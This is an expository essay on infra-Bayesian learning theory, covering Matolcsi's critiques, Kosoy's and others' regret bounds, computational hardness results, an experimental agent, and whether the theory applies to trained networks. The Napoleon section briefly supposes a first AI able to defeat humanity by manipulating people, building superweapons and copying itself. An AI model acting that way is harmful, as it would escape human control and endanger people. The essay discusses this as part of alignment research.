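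Laws help when they capture part of a pattern. Take the square-free sequence and the law "every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, and Murphy chooses the rest". A finite-state machine can keep track of this law, although it cannot keep track of the square-free numbers themselves. The relevant proportions are

turns that Murphy controls: 1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 = 2/3, or about 0.667

turns that are square-free: 6/π², or about 0.608

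Suppose each 1 gives the agent a loss of L. If Murphy shows a 1 whenever he can, the agent loses 0.667L a turn. If he instead produces the square-free sequence to trigger the bad habit, the agent loses 0.608L + 1 a turn. The second loss is larger when L is below about 17, and the habit then causes regret under this law. With Matolcsi's value of L = 10, the losses are 6.67 and 7.08, a regret of about 0.41 a turn. So an agent with low regret on this law cannot have the habit.

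These values are only illustrative. With L = 20 the two figures are 13.33 and 13.16, so Murphy has no reason to trigger the habit, and the law does not exclude the habit. A more detailed law might exclude it. Requiring a 0 on every 25th turn as well raises the threshold for L to about 31, and adding every 49th turn raises it to about 53.

The guarantee also leaves room for smaller mistakes. With L = 10, an agent that has learned the first law has a guarantee that its average cost will not exceed about 6.67. The square-free sequence costs it only 6.08. It could therefore choose Y on every second turn, pay 6.58, and still meet the guarantee. With the 25th and 49th turns included, the guaranteed limit falls to about 6.27, and the agent can choose Y on at most 19% of turns. More generally, if a mistake costs m and the agent's law is h,

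share of turns wasted ≤ (guaranteed cost under h − unavoidable cost in the real world) / m

in the long run. The closer the law comes to describing how good or bad the world really is, the less the agent can waste.

Matolcsi thinks the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning is that some class of laws is small enough to fit in an agent's head, yet detailed enough that any environment the agent is likely to meet is close to one of them. He calls this direction promising but doubts that anyone can define "likely to meet" precisely in a useful way. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists, because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can work across many domains. The success of deep learning is some evidence for such a prior, but it does not identify which laws the prior should include. A badly chosen prior over laws can also leave an agent vulnerable to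 the Morse-code trick.

### The hot stove

One of the original aims was that an agent could learn that hot stoves burn, and stop touching them, without understanding the rest of the world. Matolcsi describes a case where this fails. An agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which is what it expects if Murphy controls everything else. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. It values the sunshine and the coin more than an unburnt hand, so Murphy cannot have arranged them just to trick it into touching the stove. The agent has no plan for this situation and decides that it might as well touch the stove.

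The story follows from the arithmetic above, because unexplained good luck puts the agent ahead of its guarantee, and the agent can waste the difference and still meet the guarantee. Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair because it depends on more good luck than any of the agent's laws can explain. If some law accounts for most of the luck, the agent has much less to waste.

An obvious remedy is to add laws under which the stove always burns and the agent loses at most c per turn on average from everything else, for many values of c. Matolcsi sees a problem with "on average". A law can require at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will break any law with a fixed window. A law could instead limit the average over the agent's whole life, but it would then have to include the discount factor. The definition of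 learnability does not allow this, because it concerns what happens to regret as the agent's life gets longer while each hypothesis stays the same. Without that restriction, there could be a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, and the agent could test it only by burning itself for half its life. If the number of burns were fixed at, for example, 10,000, a sufficiently long-lived agent could test the law in a small fraction of its life.

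In the comments, Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove to explore, not to celebrate. Some of its hypotheses imply that touching the stove is sometimes good, and an agent that never tests such hypotheses cannot learn. She added that chemists may once have looked just as foolish to their neighbours, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has finished exploring, and the stove has burned it many times. Matolcsi found it strange that a change in the weather should remove the guarantee that the agent will keep away.

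Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound does not imply that the agent stays away from the stove, but she expected natural algorithms to stay away anyway. An algorithm like UCB acts on hypotheses that still look plausible. If it also followed a sensible policy for each hypothesis, it would return to the stove only if one of those hypotheses made returning worthwhile.

She tried to turn this into a stronger requirement, that a learning algorithm should converge to the "robustly optimal" policy for the true law. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of the best policies for slightly noisy versions of the law, as the noise goes to zero. With noise, every situation sometimes occurs, so the policy has to make sensible choices even in situations that Murphy would never bring about.

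Kosoy withdrew this proposal in the same discussion, writing that it "makes no sense", because several laws can be true at once. In her example, observation p carries no loss and q a loss of 1, while action a carries no loss and b a loss of 0.1. Under a law that allows anything, the only robustly optimal policy is always to choose a. But a more detailed law may also be true, under which choosing b after p makes p appear again. Choosing b is then worth the loss of 0.1, so no policy is robustly optimal under both laws. Kosoy considered adding a law under which the agent's actions never affect its observations, but thought that making this consistent might require random choices that Murphy cannot see. That could prevent the theory from representing Newcomb-like problems.

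She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never conclusively learns that the stove always burns. Touching it might always have some undiscovered benefit, so the agent has to keep exploring. This is a good reason to touch the stove now and then, but a weaker defence of the guarantee, which lets a lucky agent touch it on a fixed share of turns forever. UCB, by contrast, tries a clearly worse arm less and less often. Matolcsi's objection therefore still applies to what the theorem proves, though particular algorithms may behave much better.

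### Rates for bandits and episodes

When Matolcsi wrote, the broadest result was Kosoy's theorem on laws with finitely many states. Under this theorem, a class of such laws is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Average regret then goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't give a rate. Matolcsi set rates aside because they made no difference to the examples, so the later theorems on rates are unlikely to remove the bad habits.

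Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives rates for bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. Murphy's choices from these sets can depend on everything that has happened before. In the main case, a hypothesis consists of linear equations about the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C bring rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. One hypothesis about an arm might be that A and C are equally likely, which leaves open how often either occurs and guarantees an average reward of 0.4. If C is instead twice as likely as A, the guaranteed reward is one third. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret after T rounds is

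Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(W × T)

where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations for each arm. R and s depend on the geometry of the credal sets, and s is small when a set meets the boundary of the space of distributions at a shallow angle. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes. Its growth with √T is also the best possible for a bound that covers every hypothesis, because ordinary bandits are a special case and the thesis quotes a theorem that no policy can guarantee regret below √(KT)/10 on all bandits with K arms.

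Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover a much wider range of problems. Their laws can assign any credal set to each action, and an action can be a complete policy for one episode of a longer task. They measure the difficulty of learning a class with what they call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. An agent has to earn rewards while also finding out which laws hold. If it currently predicts M̂, the coefficient measures how much reward it may be missing under laws that its own choices would barely distinguish from M̂:

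dec(ε) = min over p of max over μ of E[ V(M) − predicted reward of a ], subject to E[ D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²

Here p is the agent's random choice of an action a, and μ is a weighting of the laws M, with total weight at most 1. D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the prediction and the nearest distribution that the law allows. If the agent predicts that an arm pays out half the time and the law allows anything from 30% to 70%, D is zero, because Murphy could be producing exactly what the agent predicts.

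The main theorem bounds regret by

R(h, T) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

where β limits the total prediction error and α limits how much the predictions overrate the rewards, each except with probability δ. Ordinary learning theory does not need a separate α, since accurate predictions cannot overrate rewards by much. Appel and Kosoy give an example of why it is needed here. A true law states that an arm yields at least 0.7. The arm really yields 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. Its predictions never conflict with the law, but they are too high on every round.

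A prediction market controls both errors. Each law has a bettor that makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions stray from it. A separate, pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overrates rewards. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning, and both errors stay small. The market only makes forecasts, which was Kosoy's earlier objection to such methods, so a separate rule chooses the actions.

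The coefficient also shows which classes are learnable in a slightly stricter sense than before, where regret must stay below T raised to some exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the prediction errors grow more slowly than T, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The upper and lower bounds do not match, as the following examples show, leaving out the prediction errors.

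| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret grows like | Lower bound on regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new method replaces the factor Z² with Z, as in ordinary linear bandits. For robust Markov decision processes that restart after every H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, the bound is H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithms. Tian and colleagues' 2020 bound grows like H²(SAT²)^(1/3), although one factor of H comes only from a different reward scale. On the same scale and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. In the same example with 10-step episodes, the new bound exceeds the total reward available until about 400,000 episodes. The new algorithm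 is also not computationally efficient. The setting rules out permanent harm from mistakes, because every episode starts afresh.

These theorems answer part of Matolcsi's question about which classes an agent can learn, and they give definite rates of convergence, where the speed was previously unknown. They do not rule out touching the stove, because they use the same benchmark as before. Appel and Kosoy keep that benchmark because, for some robust decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, so a much more demanding standard is out of reach. Kosoy made a similar case in a talk listed in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, describing imprecise probability as an alternative or a complement to the two usual approaches to nonrealizable worlds, which are aiming for the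 most accurate model in the class and competing with the best policy in hindsight.

### Finding laws that are true

Matolcsi's largest doubt was whether a manageable class of laws could describe the real world closely enough. In 2025 Gelb published a general method for deriving a simple law from a complicated model. The method merges some of the model's states and allows each merged state any transition that one of its members could have made, or any mixture of those transitions. If the original model is true, the law is also true, and any upper bound on a policy's loss under the law also holds in the full model.

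Gelb illustrates such laws with a tiger population that conservationists can either manage or leave alone. Management holds the risk of extinction to 6% a year. Without it, the risk depends on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure, so the law allows anything from 8% to 20%. Over ten years, management gives the tigers a 54% chance of surviving. Leaving them alone guarantees only an 11% chance, though it could be as high as 43%. The conservationists can compare the plans without a model of how the habitats change, as long as the yearly risk stays within the range.

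Kosoy describes the purpose of a prior over laws in much the same way. One could start with a simplicity prior that is too hard to compute with, and replace each of its hypotheses with a tractable law that is true whenever the hypothesis is. This partly answers Matolcsi, since it shows how a small agent could have true laws about a world too large for it to model, but it does not show that the laws will be informative. Merging too many states produces a law that allows almost anything, and the agent can then perform poorly and still meet the guarantee. Gelb also proved that an optimal policy exists for any prior over laws, and that such policies learn any learnable countable class of laws if the prior gives every law some weight. Gelb (2025), in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, adds a theorem about repeated Newcomb-like problems, which holds if outcomes do not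 depend on what the agent would do in situations that never occur.

### Learning every second bit

Newer results on prediction come close to the easy proof that Matolcsi wanted for the sequence in which every second bit is 0. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that give a set of possible labels for each case. The learner also predicts a set, and it makes a mistake if the set leaves out the label that appears or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. For any class with finitely many labels, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly like √N or grows like N. A class of n hypotheses allows at most n − 1 mistakes. So a learner with 100 candidate rules, one of which is that every second bit is 0, makes at most 99 mistakes if that rule is true, whatever the other bits are.

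Hypotheses that leave some labels open can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, and each requires the label 1 at one position and leaves every other position open. An adversary with enough rounds can force 999 mistakes. With any 1,000 ordinary hypotheses, which each name a single label for every position, a learner can limit its mistakes to about 10. Kosoy also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, though that hypothesis may leave most things open.

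These hypotheses contain no probabilities, so they do not cover the case that remained open for Solomonoff induction, in which every second bit is 1 with 20% probability. Appel and Kosoy's prediction market covers it if the learner has a finite list of laws that includes the right one. Suppose the list has 1,000 laws and each pair of bits counts as one observation. A general bound then implies that, with 99% probability, the sum of the squared distances between the predictions and the true law is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.2, however long the sequence is. The market's estimate for the second bit can therefore fall outside the range from 10% to 32% for at most about 1,220 pairs. The comparison with Solomonoff induction is not quite fair, because someone has to put the right law on the market's list, while Solomonoff induction starts with all computable sequences and no list of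 partial patterns.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses such hypotheses to predict sequences, adapting an algorithm by Joshi and colleagues that has a mistake bound for any finite class. The learner in this setting names a single label, which counts as correct if the true hypothesis allows it. Kosoy and Pathak's bandit learner also appeared in 2026. In an experiment that year, Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in a small test environment, but they did not prove a new bound.

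## Can an infra-Bayesian agent be computed?

Most infra-Bayesian theorems limit how much reward a learner loses and say nothing about how long it takes to choose its next action.

### Large priors and optimal policies

Matolcsi concludes in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that an infra-Bayesian agent probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed laws. The agent takes longer to learn with a broader class, and a prior over a general enough class is uncomputable, as in Solomonoff induction.

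The best policy is also hard to find, even for ordinary Bayesian agents. Planning in a world with hidden states is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Algorithms such as UCB and Exp3 avoid this difficulty by keeping regret low without looking for the best policy. An infra-Bayesian agent could do the same, but it would need an efficient algorithm with low regret on a class of laws rich enough to be useful.

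When Byrnes raised a worry about tractability, Kosoy answered that simple special cases have efficient algorithms, which leaves open whether richer classes do too. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes also suggested that an agent nobody can run might still be useful as a benchmark. Researchers could prove theorems about it and then prove how close a more efficient algorithm comes to it, though they would still have to find that algorithm.

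### Is there a prior that is both rich and tractable?

In an online exchange, a reader told Kosoy that machine learning in practice is a large search for good models that finds only approximate answers, and asked whether an infra-Bayesian guarantee could still hold under such approximations. Kosoy hoped for efficient algorithms with proved, or at least conjectured, regret bounds on a sufficiently rich class. She said that, at the time, even Bayesian theory had these algorithms only for poor classes, such as Markov decision processes with few states.

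At the other extreme is a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, which covers all short programs that finish within a fixed polynomial time. Kosoy says that efficient learning is impossible for this class. The obstacle is computing time, not data. In cryptography, for example, a short program can turn a secret 128-bit key into a long stream of random-looking bits. After a few hundred bits, almost certainly only one key fits, so a learner with unlimited computing power could predict the rest. But a computer that tried a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years to go through all 2^128.

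This impossibility depends on the unproven assumption that no shortcut for finding the key exists. Checking a key is easy, so there would be a shortcut if P = NP, meaning that a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Whether P = NP is an open problem.

Kosoy expects to find a class between these extremes that is small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful. She thinks the existence of such a class is the simplest explanation for deep learning's success, but says she can only speculate about what it looks like.

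Sterkenburg (2026) observes that researchers often suggest that Solomonoff induction may help explain deep learning. But gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, can fail where a Bayesian learner succeeds. Suppose each example is a string of 100 bits, and its label depends on whether an even or odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. A Bayesian learner can identify the subset from slightly more than 100 random examples, but gradient descent has great difficulty with such problems. The success of neural networks therefore shows that many real problems have structure that an efficient algorithm can use, which is weaker than showing that a prior describes that structure.

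### From a regret bound to an efficient learner

IUCB, the algorithm in Kosoy's 2024 thesis, keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It must search the whole set for the hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and it then plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes are informative enough to shrink the set. After every round, it must search again to decide whether to stop playing that arm. The set also becomes harder to describe each time it shrinks. The thesis leaves open when a computer could efficiently run IUCB or any other algorithm with low regret.

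Kosoy and Pathak answered this for one special case in October 2026. The arms and the outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is a linear function of both, and a law is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. Their learner doesn't keep a set of hypotheses. It keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

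1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
2. Play the arm n times and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The learner enlarges the ellipsoid only about log n times, and each block without an enlargement adds at most about √n regret. With blocks of T^(2/3) rounds, total regret grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. An improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

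The first step takes the most computation because it requires finding a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a quadratic objective and a fixed number of quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock had already proved that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. This makes the learner efficient in the theoretical sense, although a polynomial running time can still be very long.

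Small changes to the setting make it NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Suppose the arms fill a cube and not a ball. An arm then assigns each point i of a network a number x_i between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a law under which the guaranteed reward of an arm increases with

q(x) = sum over joined pairs (i, j) of (x_i − x_j)²

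One of the best arms gives every point either −1 or 1, which splits the points into two groups and separates as many joined pairs as possible. Finding such a split is a standard NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT, and 100 points have 2^100 possible labellings. The agent has to solve this problem even if it already knows the law. Learning is hard too, because anyone with an efficient learner could run it against a simulated Murphy and get a good split from the arms it chose.

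The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a ball but the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a serious limitation because a finite list of outcomes is one of the most natural cases. But if the list of arms is also short, Exp3 is an efficient learner.

In some other problems, planning is easy but learning is hard. Suppose an arm is a choice of 10 points out of 100, and under a given law, 10 particular points are all joined to one another. An agent that knows the law chooses those points. An agent that doesn't know it sees the same network in every round, and its reward is the share of pairs in its chosen group that are joined. To keep regret low, it must find a fully joined group of 10 among about 17 trillion groups. Finding such a group is NP-hard in general.

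All these results assume that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. They also concern learners that must handle every law in a class, so a narrower class may be easier. But they weaken the argument from deep learning, because deep learning is mostly evidence that prediction is feasible, and planning could still be hard for a class of laws that makes prediction easy.

Rival approaches to nonrealizable worlds have similar difficulties. One such approach, agnostic learning, assumes nothing about the world and tries to do as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it is often computationally intractable even for labelling examples, and that in reinforcement learning it usually needs too much data, however much computing power is available.

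### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and described it in May 2026. In the theory, a belief can contain infinitely many pairs (m, b), where m is a scaled distribution and b is an offset. The program stores only the extremal minimal points, which are the corners of the part of the set that can determine the worst case. In the earlier example with two arms (0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1, 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2), the possible pairs of probabilities fill a rectangle, so the program stores at most four corners. Updating on an observation creates no new corners, because the update keeps straight lines straight.

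The program combines beliefs in two ways, here shown for beliefs Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ with prior weights w₁ and w₂:

classical mixture = all points w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, with a₁ in Ψ₁ and a₂ in Ψ₂

Knightian mixture = all points in Ψ₁ or Ψ₂

The agent averages over a classical mixture and assumes the worst over a Knightian one. A designer can nest one kind inside the other. A classical mixture can have far more points than a Knightian mixture of the same beliefs. With ten beliefs of four points each, the Knightian mixture has 40 points, while the classical mixture can have up to 4^10, or about a million.

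For bandits, the program records only how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often that arm has given a reward. At every step it calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list, chooses the best policy and draws an action from it. The amount of computation grows with the number of policies times the number of stored points. If the probabilities in a policy are multiples of 0.1, there are 11 policies for two actions and 92,378 for ten. Aryal and colleagues describe their method as computationally tractable but give no running times.

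They first checked the program against an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. With a single stored point and the same prior, the two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

The second test used the rectangle above, with probabilities that could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2. Its regret against the best arm in the actual environment is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round, compared with up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always chooses arm 1. In both cases, total regret grows in proportion to time. Always choosing arm 2 has no regret by the theory's own weaker standard. The test compared the infra-Bayesian agent with classical agents that were each certain of one corner of the rectangle. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

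In the third test, the agent has to learn which of two arms is better. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, whereas the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky. One kind of Bayesian agent is greedy and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

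| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
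| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians who thought risk very unlikely, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times the greedy Bayesian's. Each wrong choice in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

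The Bayesian agent did not need an accurate prior to be cautious. If a is the probability of risk, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10a on average and the worse arm 0.3, so a Bayesian who can tell the arms apart avoids the better one whenever a is above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal and colleagues tested only 1% and 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent would also have acted like a Bayesian if its designer had given it an ordinary prior over risk. Its result depends on what the designer treats as Knightian uncertainty, much as a Bayesian's result depends on the prior.

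In both tests, the infra-Bayesian agent does better on worst-case performance, which it is designed to optimise. The tests show that the rule works as intended in a program, but they give little reason to prefer the agent to a cautious Bayesian one.

### The Newcomb test

Aryal and colleagues also ran the agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is its probability p of taking one box. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the average reward is

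p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

Taking one box is therefore best when α is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. The agent made the best choice at every level of accuracy. But the program gives the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. Any program that maximised this formula would make the same choices.

Kosoy has remarked that a classical reinforcement learner already succeeds in the original Newcomb problem when it is repeated, and fails only in some other Newcomb-like games. With α = 0.9, a learner that never randomises averages $9 when it takes one box and $2 when it takes both, so it can learn to take one. In this version, however, a learner that randomises may wrongly conclude that taking both is better. If it takes one box with a probability of 95%, the predictor predicts one-boxing 86% of the time, whichever choice the learner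 then makes, so the learner averages $8.60 when it takes one box and $9.60 when it takes both. Whether the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage here therefore depends on how the classical learner explores, and the test included no classical learner.

Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also finds the best policy in other Newcomb-like games, some of which require it to randomise. A harder test would require the agent to learn from experience how the predictor behaves in those games.

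All the tests involve only a few hypotheses, and the actions in them have no lasting effect. Aryal and colleagues are extending the work to decisions with several steps, where comparing policies one by one soon becomes impractical. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, an agent has more than two billion deterministic policies to compare over five steps.

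## Does it say anything about trained neural networks?

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical weights until it does well on a task, without giving it a list of laws or telling it to maximise its worst case. Infra-Bayesian theorems could still apply to the network if training makes it behave like the theory's ideal agent, or if researchers prove that it meets an infra-Bayesian regret bound.

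### From an ideal agent to a trained system

The usual argument for studying ideal agents is that capable systems tend to approximate an ideal solution that is much simpler than they are. Matolcsi explains this with chess in his longer critique, before giving his doubts. An ideal player follows the minimax rule, searching every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move with the best result against the best replies. No computer can do this from the opening position, but the rule is easy to state and to prove things about. Garry Kasparov and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained through games against itself, both play roughly like minimax. It would be very hard to tell from Kasparov's neurons or AlphaZero's weights whether they would lose to the scholar's mate, a well-known trap that can end a game on the fourth move. It is easier to prove that minimax avoids the trap,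 and then hope that both players are close enough to minimax to avoid it too.

Supporters hope to reason about powerful AI in the same way. AIXI is the best-known candidate for the ideal, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt at a better one that can handle nonrealizable worlds.

How much a theorem about the ideal reveals about a real system depends on how close the two are. Suppose that any policy with a probability P of causing some disaster scores at least c × P less than the best policy. If a system's expected score is within ε of the best, then

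P(disaster) ≤ ε / c

With ε = 1, the probability is at most 1% when c = 100, but could be as high as 50% when c = 2. The argument therefore works for serious blunders but not for fine distinctions. Losing to the scholar's mate is a serious blunder, and even a weak player who looks one move ahead can avoid it. Minimax doesn't help predict which of two equally good moves AlphaZero will play.

In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy described three ways her theory could apply to real systems. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine this with the theory of agents to draw conclusions about trained networks. They might use the theory to design new algorithms that replace deep learning. Or they might reason by analogy. Deep Q-learning, for example, uses a neural network to estimate the values that simple Q-learning keeps in a table,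 and mathematicians understand the simple version. Engineers might similarly base the design of a neural-network AI on an idealised agent that they can prove is aligned. Analogies can fail, though. Simple Q-learning provably converges under standard conditions, but the estimates can diverge when a network replaces the table.

### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Matolcsi agrees that capable agents approximate some ideal, but he doubts that AI systems will be close enough to it when they first become dangerous. He imagines that the first AI able to defeat humanity will have roughly the combined abilities of Napoleon, who was good at manipulating people and taking over countries, and the physicist Edward Teller, who was good at building superweapons. It will also have an immense ability to copy itself. Napoleon was a Bayesian agent in a weak sense, because he pursued his goals fairly consistently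 and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. He may have been slightly closer to an infra-Bayesian agent, since people do prepare for the worst and leave some probabilities open. But understanding the difference between the two theories would not have helped British generals predict his movements or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen.

Matolcsi expects the first AI that transforms the world to be a jumble of heuristics like the human brain, only more alien. He guesses that even a very successful mathematical theory of the brain or of deep learning would describe something quite unlike an ideal agent.

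Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, so a theorem that ideal agents avoid ruinous gambles would have been a poor guide to his behaviour. In terms of the inequality, his ε was large. Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents often differ in much subtler ways than whether they take ruinous gambles.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, by contrast, Kosoy attributes human irrationality to limited computing power and information, to random noise, or to errors that become negligible in the long run, rather than to what people fundamentally want. She reasons that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and usually change it once they learn about it. She also notes that evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some general performance guarantee underlies human intelligence.

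This is a good argument for having a theory of learning, but it does less to answer Matolcsi's objection that the features that distinguish infra-Bayesianism from its rivals won't matter in practice. A Bayesian theory, or one nobody has thought of yet, could also explain why people adapt so well.

Kosoy also argues that a theory can help people who never calculate anything with it, as the concepts of heat, work, temperature and entropy help an engineer reason informally about engines. She aims to design an AI, whereas the British generals had to predict an opponent they hadn't made. But the part of Matolcsi's example about Napoleon's schoolteacher still applies, because the schoolteacher was in much the same position as a developer who trains a network. Engineers could also measure temperature in real engines, but nobody has yet found a way to measure a law or a credal set inside a neural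 network.

It is not even clear how to measure the distance between a real system and an ideal agent. The agenda lists this as one of its key problems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that gives AIXI the highest possible score:

intelligence(π) = sum over environments μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π there. Kosoy objects that the score depends on the programming language used to measure length, with no useful limit on how much the choice of language can change it. The score also requires someone to specify the reward. If observers have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, they can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what the agent did. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on similar grounds that behaviour alone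 cannot reveal an agent's utility function. Kosoy disagrees, but a claim that a network approximates an ideal agent has little content until someone specifies which goals and beliefs count as plausible.

### Which ideal would training favour?

A reader asked Matolcsi whether training would produce infra-Bayesian behaviour. The reader argued that an agent that always prepared for the worst would do worse than a Bayesian one if the training data contained few adversaries. Matolcsi agreed that the caution seemed excessive, though he pointed out that no real agent can be fully Bayesian either. He guessed that only the basic Bayesian idea, that agents update on evidence, would help people understand how an AI thinks.

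Training conditions affect whether a network behaves like an infra-Bayesian agent. For example, a network might choose between arm X, which always yields 0.5, and arm Y, which yields 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, or 0 otherwise. If the simulator picks this probability uniformly at random each round, Y yields 0.6 on average, so training favours Y. If an opponent picks the probability to minimise the network's reward, Y yields 0.3 on average, so training favours X. The network trained against the opponent behaves like an infra-Bayesian agent whose only law is that Y's probability of yielding 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

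A network that chooses Y is not necessarily a counterexample to the theory. An infra-Bayesian agent in the first simulator might also have a law under which each pull of Y pays with a probability of at least 0.55, and it could learn that law and choose Y too. A Bayesian with a pessimistic enough prior would choose X. The choice of arm is therefore weak evidence about which theory describes the network better, unless someone specifies the prior in advance.

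Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, sketches a theorem about why selection would produce learning agents at all. Take an environment so complex that no program can reproduce it, and suppose that some program nevertheless acts almost perfectly there in the long run:

(1 − γ) × [ best expected reward − the program's expected reward ] → 0 as γ → 1

Both rewards are totals over time, discounted by a factor γ per step. If the program did this well in only one environment, then the program and the reward function would together identify that environment with a finite amount of information, which is impossible. So the program must do this well in infinitely many environments, and Kosoy concludes that it is a learning algorithm for an infinite class of hypotheses.

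The class might be trivial, though. Suppose an environment displays an uncomputable sequence of bits that has no effect on rewards, and action X is always best. The policy "always choose X" is optimal whatever the sequence is, but it doesn't learn anything. Kosoy notes that one could probably say something more precise about how large the class must be. She also leaves open whether the program has to be an infra-Bayesian learner, which she would need to show to connect the theorem to her theory. The sketch is about programs that do almost perfectly over unlimited time, and it does not show that gradient descent finds them.

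### Will an understandable design come first?

Matolcsi also doubts that something people understand will replace deep learning. Even if a transparent infra-Bayesian AI is possible, he expects opaque training methods to produce a transformative AI first. He can easily imagine a new method taking over from deep learning, but he would be "profoundly surprised" if it turned out to be nice and understandable.

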